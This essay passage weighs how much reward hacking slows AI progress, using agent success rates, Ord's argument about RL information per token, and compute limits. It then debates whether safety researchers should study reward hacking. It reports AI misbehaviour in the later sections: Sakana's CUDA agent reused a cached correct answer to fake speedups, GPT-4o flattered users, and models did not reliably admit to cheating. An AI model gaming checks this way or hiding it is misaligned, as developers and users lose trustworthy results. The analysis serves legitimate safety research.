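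Results from AI research itself don't fit the pattern as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for its researchers without human help. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing code to run models and serve them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

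If ease of checking determined these results, the order would probably be reversed. An engineer can run serving code, compare its outputs and measure its speed, but it is hard to know whether an agent has noticed everything wrong with a training run. However, serving code may simply be harder to write, and missed problems could have inflated the 79%, since an unnoticed failure looks like a success. OpenAI didn't sort its tasks by how easy they are to check, so these figures are at best a weak test of whether ease of checking matters.

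They also show success at one time rather than the speed of improvement. OpenAI reports changes over time by the length of the task instead:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Progress was fast in both groups, though OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

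A better test comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A program can score this code, so a lack of good checks can't explain why progress didn't accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of set-up.

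There is much less evidence about open-ended work. METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it is unknown how far the gains on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended ones. Work that is hard to reward is usually hard to measure too, so AI could be improving at it faster or slower than it appears.

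### Ord's argument about information

Uneven progress may have more to do with how little a model learns from each attempt. Ord makes this case in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token of text tells the model whether its prediction was right, which is worth up to about 16 bits of information at the start of training and perhaps 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback. If it passes with probability p, the expected information in the result is

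−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is at most 1 bit, when the model passes half the time, and falls to 0.14 bits when it passes 2% of the time. Ord's estimates for longer tasks are rough because companies rarely publish how long their models' attempts are.

| Kind of training | Tokens per result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of the run | 1 | about 3 bits |
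| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

Reward hacking reduces the useful information further, but by a much smaller factor than the move from reasoning problems to long agent tasks, which cuts the information per token a hundredfold. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all attempts and half of those are hacks, so that only a quarter of attempts are correct. A perfect verifier's verdict would carry 0.81 bits of information about whether an attempt was correct, while this verifier's carries 0.31 bits, about 60% less. In addition to reducing information, hacks push the model in the wrong direction.

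Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits, that models may not absorb all the information pretraining offers, and that a bit about whether a task succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the exact wording of an internet comment. Developers could provide more information by scoring partial success, although partial rewards taught the brick-stacking robot to flip its brick.

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning has worked so well anyway because it produces deep skill in the areas developers choose to train on, though it improves other areas less than pretraining does. If so, mathematics and programming advanced quickly partly because developers concentrated on them. The WeirdML results fit this explanation better than they fit one based on hacking. In general, the two explanations are hard to separate, because developers probably chose mathematics and programming partly because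 answers in those areas can be checked reliably.

The cost of compute could also slow reinforcement learning, even without reward hacking. When reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer could increase it tenfold and add only 9% to total training compute. Once the two stages use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Compute for experiments is another possible limit. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) argues that the recent doubling of pace rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage makes extra research labour useless, but that a shortage could still matter later. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with the company's measures of activity. In informal polls described by Brinsa, Anthropic staff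 said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Reward hacking may account for some of that gap, but so could waiting for training runs and trying ideas that don't work.

### Safety work or capability work?

The size of the slowdown also matters to people deciding whether to work on reward hacking. The LessWrong post recommends that more AI safety researchers do so, but it also gives several arguments against this. AI companies already have a strong commercial incentive to fix hacking, since it makes their models less usable and holds back their training. They may solve it by themselves, and then outside researchers would have added little. If they can't, outside help could make models safer but also speed up AI progress, which many safety researchers would rather see slow down.

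The more reward hacking slows AI progress, the more fixing it would speed progress up. If it wastes a tenth of potential progress, eliminating it would raise the pace by about 11%, and if it wastes half, the pace would double. Someone who thinks the slowdown is small therefore has little reason to worry that fixing reward hacking would accelerate AI.

The post's main reply is that companies may settle for quick fixes, such as training away the hacks they see without checking whether the model still uses ones that are harder to detect. Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer", an agent for speeding up code on graphics processors, shows how a developer can miss a hack. The evaluation ran the original program first, which left the correct answer in memory. The agent's "optimised" program then reused that answer without doing any calculation. Sakana didn't notice, and independent researchers found the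 problem after the release.

Commercial incentives clearly lead developers to fix some hacks. The Qwen Team's monitor raised the rate of clean passes, so a company would want something like it even if it cared only about capability. Anthropic paused other changes to its production environments for about a month so that it could repair them. But the incentives are weaker when customers can't see the hack, and they can encourage the hack when customers like it, as many liked GPT-4o's flattery. Outside researchers probably contribute most by studying these cases and side effects such as dishonesty on unrelated tasks. This work is also less likely to speed up capabilities.

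Two other objections in the post are harder to answer in general. Some safety researchers think that most reward hacking has little to do with the worst dangers, and would rather study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Many of the most useful experiments also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which is difficult to do outside a major AI company.

A commenter on the post defended the work as practice for more dangerous systems. The commenter argued that current models probably understand that their hacks go against what users want, so getting them to stop is a lot like getting a far more capable model to follow its developers' intentions. The two main differences, in the commenter's view, were that people could still spot most hacks with enough effort and that models would probably admit to hacking if pressed. By July 2026, AISI had found that leading models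 didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked.
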